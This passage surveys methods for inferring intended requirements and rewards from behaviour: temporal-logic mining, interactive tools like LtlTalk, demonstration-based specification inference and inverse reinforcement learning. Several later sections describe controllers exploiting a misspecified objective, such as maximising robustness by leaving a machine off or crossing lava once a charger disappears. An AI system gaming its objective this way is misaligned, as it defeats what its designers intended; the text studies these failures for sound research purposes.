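Labelling takes time, so it helps to label the most informative runs. In the bumper example, the undecided gap is 6.4 seconds wide. If the program could always produce a run in the middle of the gap, five labels would narrow it to 0.2 seconds, because each label halves it.

In active mining, as in *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), the program queries the system. Here it would query a person instead, for example about whether a stop of 4.8 seconds is too long.

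A pool of student solutions may not include a robot with a 4.8-second stop. In *Clustering-Based Active Learning for CPSGrader*, Juniwal, Jain and colleagues (2015) therefore group the existing solutions by similarity and choose a few for the expert to label. They aim to identify faults more accurately than if the expert labeled the same number of randomly chosen solutions, and they report that the method is effective on data from the campus course.

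The grouping depends on how similarity is measured. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the grader used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two curves in time to see how well they match. In their simulated lane changes, this method misleadingly grouped a car that swung far past its new lane with one that barely overshot, because the two had moved alike before the lane change. Grouping the traces by their fitted overshoot separated the two cars.

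But grouping by fitted parameters can also mix different behaviours. In recordings from a Los Angeles freeway, the same researchers found a group of 115 vehicles that had similar parameter values when fitted to their template. One car moved over a lane, stayed there for about a minute, and moved over again. Another used a lane to overtake, returned, and soon changed lanes again. If an expert labelled only the first car and the program applied that label to the whole group, the second car might get a label the expert would not have given it.

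### Asking about runs on which two formulas disagree

A user can also help a program choose between candidate formulas without seeing them. The program finds a run that one candidate permits and another forbids, and the user says whether the run is acceptable. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) uses this method in LtlTalk, a tool for instructing a simulated robot that crosses wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured shapes.

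In their main example, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and demonstrates the task once by steering the robot to that tile and picking up a red item. LtlTalk finds four formulas in linear temporal logic that fit both the command and the demonstration. It then shows the user two new runs:

- In run 1, the only item on the tile is a green triangle, and the robot takes it.
- In run 2, there are two red items on the tile. The robot takes one of them and never crosses a wet tile.

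| Candidate | Permits run 1? | Permits run 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Take one red item | no | yes |
| Take one item of any colour | yes | yes |
| Take every red item | no | no |
| Cross a wet tile, then take every red item | no | no |

The user rejects run 1, which eliminates the second candidate. The user then accepts run 2, which eliminates the last two. Only "take one red item" remains, and the user has not had to read a formula.

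This catches an error that the demonstration couldn't reveal, because the demonstration satisfied all four candidates. Gavran and colleagues report that LtlTalk learned most of the common tasks they tried in under 20 seconds, using one demonstration and fewer than four questions.

The user doesn't have to supply negative examples, because LtlTalk creates them from the demonstration. It relies on the assumptions that the user stopped as soon as the task was done and that every action was necessary, so any shortened version of the demonstration counts as a failure. These assumptions are reasonable when somebody deliberately demonstrates a task. But if the user steered the robot back to its starting point out of habit, LtlTalk would treat the return trip as part of the task.

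The questions can only decide between the candidates on the list, and a setting limits the number of candidates. Suppose the user also wants the robot to stay out of one corner of the room. None of the four candidates mentions the corner, so LtlTalk does not choose questions to test it, and the final formula lets the robot go there. A single wrong answer can also eliminate the correct formula. If the user had accepted run 1 by mistake, only "take one item of any colour" would have remained.

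*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies a similar combination of descriptions and demonstrations to STL, where candidate requirements can also differ in their numbers. In the temperature example, a program could distinguish "at most 97" from "at most 120" by showing someone a run that peaks at 105 degrees, but that person would have to know how hot the machine can safely get.

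### Checks for formulas that require nothing

Some formulas can't express anybody's intent because they rule nothing out, and a program can find many of these without asking anyone. The main problems it can look for are:

- **Trivially true formulas.** Every trace satisfies "the temperature is always at most 97 or at least 90". A solver can show this by searching for a trace that violates the formula and proving that none exists.
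- **Redundant parts.** In "always at most 97 and always at most 120", the second limit adds nothing. The program can remove one part at a time and test whether the formula still permits exactly the same traces.
- **Vacuous satisfaction.** A machine that never exceeds 200 degrees satisfies "whenever the temperature exceeds 200, the pump stops within a second", even if the pump is broken. The program can check whether the condition ever occurs in the traces.

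The last check would have caught the missing "always" in the TeLEx steering example. Given the engine's maximum speed, a redundancy check could also have flagged the 4,997 rpm limit in one of the gearbox formulas.

Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos combined checks of this kind with ViSpec, a graphical tool that converts an engineer's drawing of a requirement into a temporal logic formula. The combination makes sense because people who draw a requirement can still forget a condition or add one that has no effect.

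When a formula specifies a controller, a program can also check whether it is realizable, meaning that some controller could satisfy it whatever its surroundings do. "The lamp is on now exactly when somebody will press the button in the next second" isn't realizable, because no controller can know what the person will do. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, show that miners often return unrealizable formulas even when given traces labeled good and bad. They took 120 known specifications, generated 20 good and 20 bad traces for each, and gave the traces to two miners with a time limit of three minutes.

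An existing tool, ATLAS, searched all of linear temporal logic and returned 51 formulas, 12 of which were unrealizable. On the half of the benchmarks taken from a competition for controller-building tools, it returned 18 formulas, all of which fitted their labelled traces. Nine were unrealizable, and the other nine were so trivial that a controller with a single state, and therefore no memory, could satisfy them.

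Kouteili and colleagues' own miner, GR1MINE, returned 98 formulas, all realizable. It considers only formulas of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system keeps its guarantees". The user has to specify which variables belong to the system and which to its surroundings, so the improvement comes partly from this extra knowledge.

A formula can pass all of these checks and still not be what anyone wants. In an example from the same paper, a developer hopes to find the rule "whenever a happens, b eventually follows", but the miner returns "a or not b". This shorter formula applies only to the first moment of a trace and happens to separate the good samples from the bad ones. It is not trivially true, it has no redundant part, and it is realizable if the system controls a or b. Showing that it is the wrong rule requires a person's judgment or a new trace that satisfies only one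 of the two formulas.

### Language models that translate written requirements

If the designers wrote down what they wanted, a language model can translate it into STL. The translation doesn't need traces, so a bug in the system can't get into the formula through them.

Even a simple sentence requires some calculation. If an aircraft has to be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more at some moment within half an hour, the formula in metres and seconds is:

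eventually[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to do this. The model works out the structure of the formula and calls ordinary programs for conversions and arithmetic, which makes the steps easy to inspect. They report that it outperforms earlier systems in automatic scoring and in the judgment of human reviewers.

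They built a benchmark of 28,880 pairs of sentences and formulas in English and Chinese, covering 33 kinds of engineering situation, and give the model's answers two scores. The first checks only whether the formula has the right structure of operators. The second also requires the right signals, limits and times, with a small tolerance for the numbers. Human reviewers also check answers, because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing.

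These scores measure agreement with a reference formula. For most of the benchmark, a template and a choice of numbers determined that formula first, and a language model then wrote a sentence to match it. Real documents often start from a vague wish rather than a precise requirement. Ye and colleagues also collected about 200 requirements that people wrote without the templates. These are a more realistic test, but someone still had to choose a formula for each one.

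The choice can matter even for a clear sentence. Consider "when the temperature rises above 90 degrees, the fan starts within 5 seconds", for a machine that is already at 95 degrees when the recording begins. The fan has to start if "rises above" means being above the limit, but not if it means crossing it. Ye and colleagues' annotators treat such phrases as a crossing only when the requirement explicitly describes a change. This is a sensible convention for a benchmark, but a designer who wrote the sentence may have intended the other reading.

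*Natural Synthesis* (2026) has language models build digital circuits from written descriptions. In one version, a model first translates the description into temporal logic and then designs a circuit that should satisfy the translation. The researchers check the circuit against both this translation and a correct handwritten formula. The second check is essential for measuring intent because, if the model misunderstood the description, the circuit could satisfy the faulty translation and only the handwritten formula would expose the error. An engineer on a real project usually has no such formula, since the translation was supposed to make writing one unnecessary.

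Translation also can't supply what the document leaves out. Ho and colleagues note that it relies on clear and comprehensive text. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives "smooth steering" as an example of an industrial requirement. A language model could turn this into a limit on how quickly the car's sideways acceleration changes, and could probably suggest a number that many engineers would find reasonable. But the number would be a guess about what these designers wanted, and even a better model would still need input from them.

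Even when a document gives a number, it can be useful to mine the traces and compare the two. Suppose an old manual for the machine in the temperature example gives a limit of 90 degrees, and the mined limit is 97. Either the machine has a fault, or somebody relaxed the limit and never updated the manual. The engineer can't tell which from the comparison, but now has a specific question to ask that wouldn't have come up from the manual or the traces alone.

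## Task formulas and reward functions inferred from behaviour

LtlTalk's users demonstrated a task once and then answered questions about it. Other systems infer the goal from demonstrations alone. A demonstration is better evidence of intent than a recording of rush-hour traffic, but people sometimes fail at what they are trying to do. A tight formula has to hold on every trace, so one failed demonstration can exclude a rule the demonstrator was trying to follow.

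### Goals that a demonstrator reaches more often than chance

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) allows for failed demonstrations by comparing the demonstrator with someone who acts at random. If the demonstrator usually satisfies a formula that random actions would rarely satisfy, the formula is probably close to what they were aiming for.

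The scoring rule needs two numbers for each candidate formula. One is d, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it. The other is c, the probability that a run of random actions would satisfy it. If d is less than c, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

d · ln(d/c) + (1 − d) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − c)),

where the second part counts as 0 if d is 1. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The rule follows from assuming that the demonstrator satisfies the intended formula with probability d, and assuming as little as possible about everything else they do.

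As an invented example, suppose someone steers a robot to a charger ten times, in a room with patches of lava, and slips into the lava once:

| Candidate goal | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Chance with random actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all ("true") | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Reach the charger | 10 of 10 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Reach the charger and never touch lava | 9 of 10 | 5% | 2.38 |
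| Do not do both of these | 1 of 10 | 95% | 0 |

The third goal scores highest, although one demonstration violates it. If the second and third goals seemed equally plausible beforehand, ten demonstrations make the third about 2,100 times as probable as the second. A tight miner would have rejected the third goal because of the one violation. The formula "true" scores 0 because random actions satisfy it too.

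The last row is the exact opposite of the third. Without the rule about d being less than c, it would also score 2.38, because the calculation only measures how unusual the behaviour is. A person who avoids lava nine times out of ten could be trying to avoid it, or trying to touch it and usually failing. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove this symmetry by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. This is a reasonable assumption about someone demonstrating a task, but it doesn't come from the traces.

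The tolerance for failure also has a limit. With two slips in ten, the third goal still scores highest, at 1.91. With three, its score falls to 1.50, and the program would infer that the demonstrator only wanted to reach the charger, even if they had been doing their best to avoid the lava.

The researchers tested their method in a small grid world with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The robot already knew to reach a charger and never touch lava. A person then gave five demonstrations to convey that a wet robot must also dry off before recharging. The program searched 930 candidate formulas in about 95 seconds and returned exactly this rule. The candidates included strange goals, such as getting wet before entering lava.

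Five traces are very few for a rule that depends on the order of past events, but the researchers made the search easier by choosing the four tile colours as the vocabulary and a grammar that could express the answer. They report no test of how the result changes when the demonstrator fails more often. The program also needs a model of the world to calculate what random actions would do. Roy and colleagues point out that their method, which looks for the most specific formula, can treat the system as a black box.

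A sequel, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), also assumes that the teacher attempts the task and may fail, but it uses a different model of how the teacher chooses actions when the results of those actions are partly random.

### Setting a dinner table

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) give each candidate formula a probability instead of returning only the best one. Their linear temporal logic formulas have three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be completed, and the order in which some subtasks must happen.

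The method favours stricter formulas, as tight mining does. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with n conditions gets a weight proportional to 2ⁿ. The weight grows with n because n conditions can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, only one of which satisfies the formula, so a demonstration is less likely to satisfy a long formula by luck. When the researchers tried a version that ignored the number of conditions, it tended towards simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied.

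A demonstration that violates a formula makes the formula less probable but doesn't rule it out. The researchers set the penalty so that one violation cancels the evidence from four demonstrations that satisfy the formula.

The researchers collected 71 demonstrations from six people, who set a table with up to eight pieces while keeping their hands away from a centrepiece. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. The researchers knew the correct rules: keep both wrists out of the area around the centrepiece, place every piece that the meal requires, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

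The result depended on the program's prior over the order of subtasks. With a prior that favoured a few separate sequences, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With one that favoured branching sequences, which tend to be longer, the program added rules. Its best formula from all 71 demonstrations required people to place the fork before the spoon.

People had followed this order out of habit in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, but nobody had asked them to. Shah and colleagues note that extra ordering rules are too restrictive but don't lead to incorrect behaviour. That is true for a robot that follows the formula, because it will still set the table properly. But a monitor that used the same formula to judge people would reject the other four demonstrations, which were also correct.

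The journal article reports more than 90% similarity between the inferred and correct formulas. Similarity is measured as the proportion of conditions they share, so one unwanted condition among many barely lowers the figure. The method appeared earlier in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), which was motivated by the idea that people can often recognise a correct performance before they can give one. A reviewer of that paper objected that the test tasks didn't match this motivation, since anyone can set a table.

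In a case from the article that fits the question better, a mission commander judged whether simulated air-combat missions had achieved their objectives, and the program learned formulas from these verdicts. Nobody knew the correct formulas, so Shah and colleagues compared the program's predictions with the commander's verdicts on other missions and found that the two agreed well.

### Errors in the recording

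Sensors sometimes record a correct demonstration wrongly. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) deal with this by considering every trace that differs from the recording in at most k readings. For example, a two-step recording of two signals, a and b, might have only a on at the first step and only b on at the second. With k = 1, the possible traces are the recording itself and four versions with one reading changed. The learned formula has to agree with at least one of these five. Fahim and colleagues report that when traces are uncertain, their method finds formulas closer to the correct ones than an existing learner does.

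The user has to know k, and allowing for errors can easily make too many formulas fit. For example, if any one reading may be wrong, the formula "a is on at the first step" is compatible with every possible set of labelled traces, because changing the first reading of a makes the formula true or false as required. A learner that allows for recording errors therefore needs further restrictions to avoid this new kind of trivial answer. The learner also can't distinguish a faulty sensor from a person who really did touch the lava for one step.

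### Inferring a reward function

A goal can be expressed as a reward function instead of a formula. In reinforcement learning, this function determines how much each situation or action is worth, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A machine could then pursue the same reward in new situations, where copying the person's actions might not help.

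Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to their paper, gives the condition for a world with finitely many states. If the person always takes action 1, their behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

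R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action 1 and another action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they keep taking action 1. The condition therefore requires action 1 to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

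If the reward is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds. It would also hold for any other behaviour, since every behaviour would receive zero reward. The zero reward makes every behaviour optimal, just as the formula "true" accepts every trace, so neither contains any information about what the person wanted.

Infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal behaviour. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes a result by Ng and colleagues, who showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which behaviour is best, whatever function Φ is. Without discounting (γ = 1), this is like paying drivers 5 euros to enter a town and charging them 5 euros to leave. Someone who drives through gains nothing, so the payments don't affect the choice of route.

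To choose among reward functions that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell look for the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin, with a limit on the size of the rewards. They also prefer small rewards. Tightness in requirement mining is the same kind of solution and has the same weakness. A driver who takes the coast road may strongly prefer it or hardly care, but the margin rule produces a strong preference in both cases. A tight miner similarly returns a strict limit whether or not the designers wanted one.

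The preference can conflict with the data. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that some margin-based methods produce behaviour that assigns zero probability to some demonstrated actions. TeLEx failed similarly when it returned a formula that none of its 20 traces satisfied.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups the classic methods for inferring rewards from behaviour into three families: margin methods; Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each reward function; and maximum-entropy methods, which commit as little as possible to any particular reward. Maximum-entropy methods usually assume that people choose better actions more often but not always, so they can handle a demonstrator who occasionally makes mistakes.

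### One behaviour and opposite wishes

All these methods assume that the person is at least roughly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

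Suppose a driver brakes before a sharp bend. One explanation is a reward R that gives 1 for braking and −1 for keeping the speed, together with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Another is the reward −R, which gives −1 for braking and 1 for keeping the speed, together with a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. Both explanations predict that the driver brakes, but under the first the driver wants to slow down, and under the second the driver wants to keep the speed and always picks the wrong action.

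The second explanation is about as simple as the first, even though it sounds absurd. Written as computer programs, the two differ only in a couple of minus signs, so they are almost equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same is true for any pair of planner and reward, as long as the programming language is reasonable. We therefore can't distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

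It may even favour worse explanations. Three extreme ones are always among the simplest:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants nothing | 0 everywhere | does the observed actions whatever the reward is |
| The person makes no mistakes | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | picks the highest immediate reward |
| The person makes only mistakes | −1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | picks the lowest immediate reward |

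The first resembles the formula "true". The second resembles a tight formula, because it treats everything the person did as wanted and everything else as worse. Faults enter mined requirements through this kind of reading.

The intended explanation, with sensible wishes and realistic human errors, is probably longer than any of these, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number influences the price a person will pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally and present it as a conjecture. It seems likely, but their main point doesn't depend on it, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the intended one in any case.

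Acting on the inferred reward could have serious consequences. If a machine has no information about how rational the person is, for any course of action it takes there is a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

The paper also gives a more natural example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat. She might want money, and call because Bob is unlikely to have those tens. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and call because his confident play suggests that he does have them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under both because each is paired with a different estimate of Bob's cards.

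Engineers make the same kind of judgment when they call behaviour a bug, as the diesel designers did with the swinging pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises behind such judgments normative assumptions. They note that people routinely agree about what others want and where others go wrong, so people must share many of these assumptions.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Researchers choose a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses three common ones. The first assumes that people always act optimally. The other two, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, assume that people act somewhat randomly but favour better actions. For each model, the paper shows exactly which reward functions can't be distinguished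 by observing behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

Occasional mistakes can make a reward easier to identify. Suppose a person chooses between two roads, and the probability of taking each is proportional to e raised to its value. If the coast road is worth 2 more than the inland road, the person takes it about 88% of the time. If it is worth 5 more, they take it about 99% of the time. Someone who always chose the better road would take the coast road every time in both cases, so their behaviour wouldn't show how strong the preference was. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

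This only works if the mistakes are random. Suppose the driver would prefer the faster inland road but wrongly believes it is usually jammed, and so takes the coast road on nine trips out of ten. A program that treats mistakes as random will calculate that the coast road is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to this driver, even though the driver's true preference is for the inland road. Data from a thousand more trips would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

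*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error in the inferred reward. The first is imperfect estimation of the person's behaviour, and the paper bounds the resulting error. The second is a wrong model of how the person decides, in which case the calculation still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

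Some wrong assumptions are less harmful. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or who acts more or less randomly than the program assumes. In the second case, the demonstrator's resulting loss is at most a constant times (η′/η − 1)², where η is the assumed precision of their choices and η′ is the real one. The squared factor is 0.01 if the assumption is off by 10% and 0.25 if it is off by 50%, so a small error about randomness causes very little loss. The analysis applies only when a reward close to the true one explains the behaviour, which isn't the case for the driver with the false belief about traffic.

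Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free behavioural model, so they want to know when a mostly accurate one is good enough. The earlier experiments they survey had mixed results. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options a person could choose from is sometimes catastrophic.

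### Adding information about people

One response is to make the behavioural models more realistic. Researchers have modelled people who are short-sighted or dislike risk. Earlier methods assumed that people's behaviour was fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning a task, whose early mistakes shouldn't count as preferences. Programs can also learn a behavioural model from data, but Skalse and Abate report that a group that tried this had significant practical difficulties.

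Watching someone in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Closing the coast road, for example, would show how the driver ranks the remaining routes. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues proved that combining environments can narrow down the possible rewards. This doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs, because a planner that minimises −R behaves the same as one that maximises R in every environment. Seeing Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would make her goal easier to guess, but only for an observer who already assumes that she is trying to get what she wants.

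A single fact from outside the behaviour can make the reward exactly identifiable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such condition, found by van der Laan and colleagues, which is that a known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every state. For example, a researcher might know that doing nothing is always worth zero. Similarly, in the temperature example, a remark that one run was fine and another was a fault ruled out both stories about the limit. In both cases somebody has to know the extra fact, and if it is false, the precise answer will be wrong.

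Lima and colleagues (2006) describe a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which an evaluator judges how good different behaviours are relative to each other, instead of demonstrating them. This is useful when a person can recognise good driving but can't drive well. The method assumes that people judge behaviour competently, rather than that they act competently on their wishes.

Any consistent error in raters' judgments becomes part of the reward. Suppose raters compare pairs of driving clips, and a program fits a reward so that the probability of preferring the first clip to the second is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the clips' rewards. If two clips are equally safe but raters pick the smoother one 70% of the time because it looks safer, the program gives the smoother clip an extra reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding raters with the same tendency would make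 this estimate more precise without correcting the error. A car trained on the reward would accept a slightly more dangerous manoeuvre if it looked smooth enough.

### How far the comparison with mined formulas holds

Both fields must deal with ambiguity and with mistakes in the data. They also need an assumption that connects what happened to what somebody wanted, such as "this machine mostly works as intended" or "this person usually chooses what they prefer".

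Formulas are easier to check than reward functions, however. Whether a trace satisfies "never touch lava" depends only on that trace, so an engineer who finds a formula hard to judge by reading can test it on any recording or search for a run that satisfies it but still looks wrong. A reward of −2 for touching lava may or may not keep a robot out of the lava, depending on the other rewards, the discount factor and the map.

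Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations of recharging without touching lava in a grid world. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximised this reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. After the researchers removed one charging tile, a robot maximising the same reward went through the lava.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the charger is worth 10 points, touching lava costs 2, and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.69:

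| Route | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps to the nearest charger, no lava | 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29 |
| 4 steps to another charger, with lava at step 2 | 10 × 0.69⁴ − 2 × 0.69² = 1.31 |
| 8 steps to the other charger, around the lava | 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51 |

As long as the nearest charger exists, the robot takes the first route and the reward seems correct. Without that charger, the second route is best. The demonstrations don't show how bad lava is compared with a long detour, because the robot never had to choose between them on the original map.

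The paper presents its formula as robust to this change, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In the formula experiment, the robot received the lava rule in advance and only had to learn the drying rule. In the reward experiment, the danger of lava had to be inferred from the demonstrations alone. A formula learner that missed the lava rule would have sent the robot through the lava too. The experiment does support the claim that formulas are easier to combine. Joining two rules with "and" requires the robot to obey both, while adding two rewards lets it trade one off against the other.

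The bigger difference is in how people use the results. Engineers usually use a mined formula as a limit to monitor, so a wrong formula causes false alarms or missed faults but doesn't change how the machine behaves. A machine that maximises an inferred reward searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be one that nobody demonstrated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem: how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about what it will do once its environment changes. Different internal models of the world can fit the same past behaviour, so the paper examines which actions are possible under all of them instead of seeking a single prediction.

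This difference comes from the use, not the mathematics. Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward used only to imitate someone doesn't have to match their intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. A formula becomes as risky as a reward when a program designs a controller to satisfy it. In the corridor example, the tight box around 20 paths also contained the obstacle. A monitor using that formula would only fail to flag a collision, but a controller that took the shortest path inside the box might drive into the obstacle.

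### Using robustness as a reward

Some researchers combine the two approaches by training a controller to maximise the robustness of an STL formula. Robustness can serve as a reward because it is already a number, but a high value means the machine is far inside the limit, which isn't necessarily what the designer wants.

The mined requirement that the temperature never exceeds 97 degrees has a robustness of 97 minus the highest temperature in the run. A monitor treats peaks of 60 and 90 degrees alike, because both pass. A controller that maximises robustness scores higher with a peak of 60 than 90, and higher still with 20, so its best strategy would be to leave the machine off. Similarly, under the mined speed limit for bends, a car would score highest by taking every bend as slowly as possible.

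Averages cause another problem. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that maximising expected robustness can favour a controller that does extremely well on a few runs and often violates the formula. Suppose controller A always peaks at 96 degrees, while controller B peaks at 50 degrees in 40% of runs and at 100 degrees in the rest:

| Controller | Runs that satisfy the limit | Average robustness |
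|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 |
| B | 40% | 0.4 × 47 − 0.6 × 3 = 17 |

By average robustness, B is much better, although it breaks the limit in most runs.

Robustness also depends on the whole history of a run, while standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. If the machine reached 99 degrees an hour ago, the robustness stays at −2 or lower however cool the machine is now. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore translate the formula into an automaton with a clock that tracks the relevant history, and reward the controller for satisfying the formula, with some allowance for errors in the observations. They prove that a controller that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, controllers trained this way satisfied the formula more often than controllers trained with robustness as the reward.

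This makes the controller follow the formula more closely, so it matters more whether the formula is right. A machine that never starts satisfies "at most 97 degrees" with probability 1, so somebody has to add a goal, such as producing as many parts as possible. If heat speeds up production, the controller will then run the machine at close to 97 degrees for hours. In the original data, the machine reached that temperature in only one run out of three. If the designers had meant 90 degrees because of the seal, a fault in the traces would have become the normal way to run the machine.
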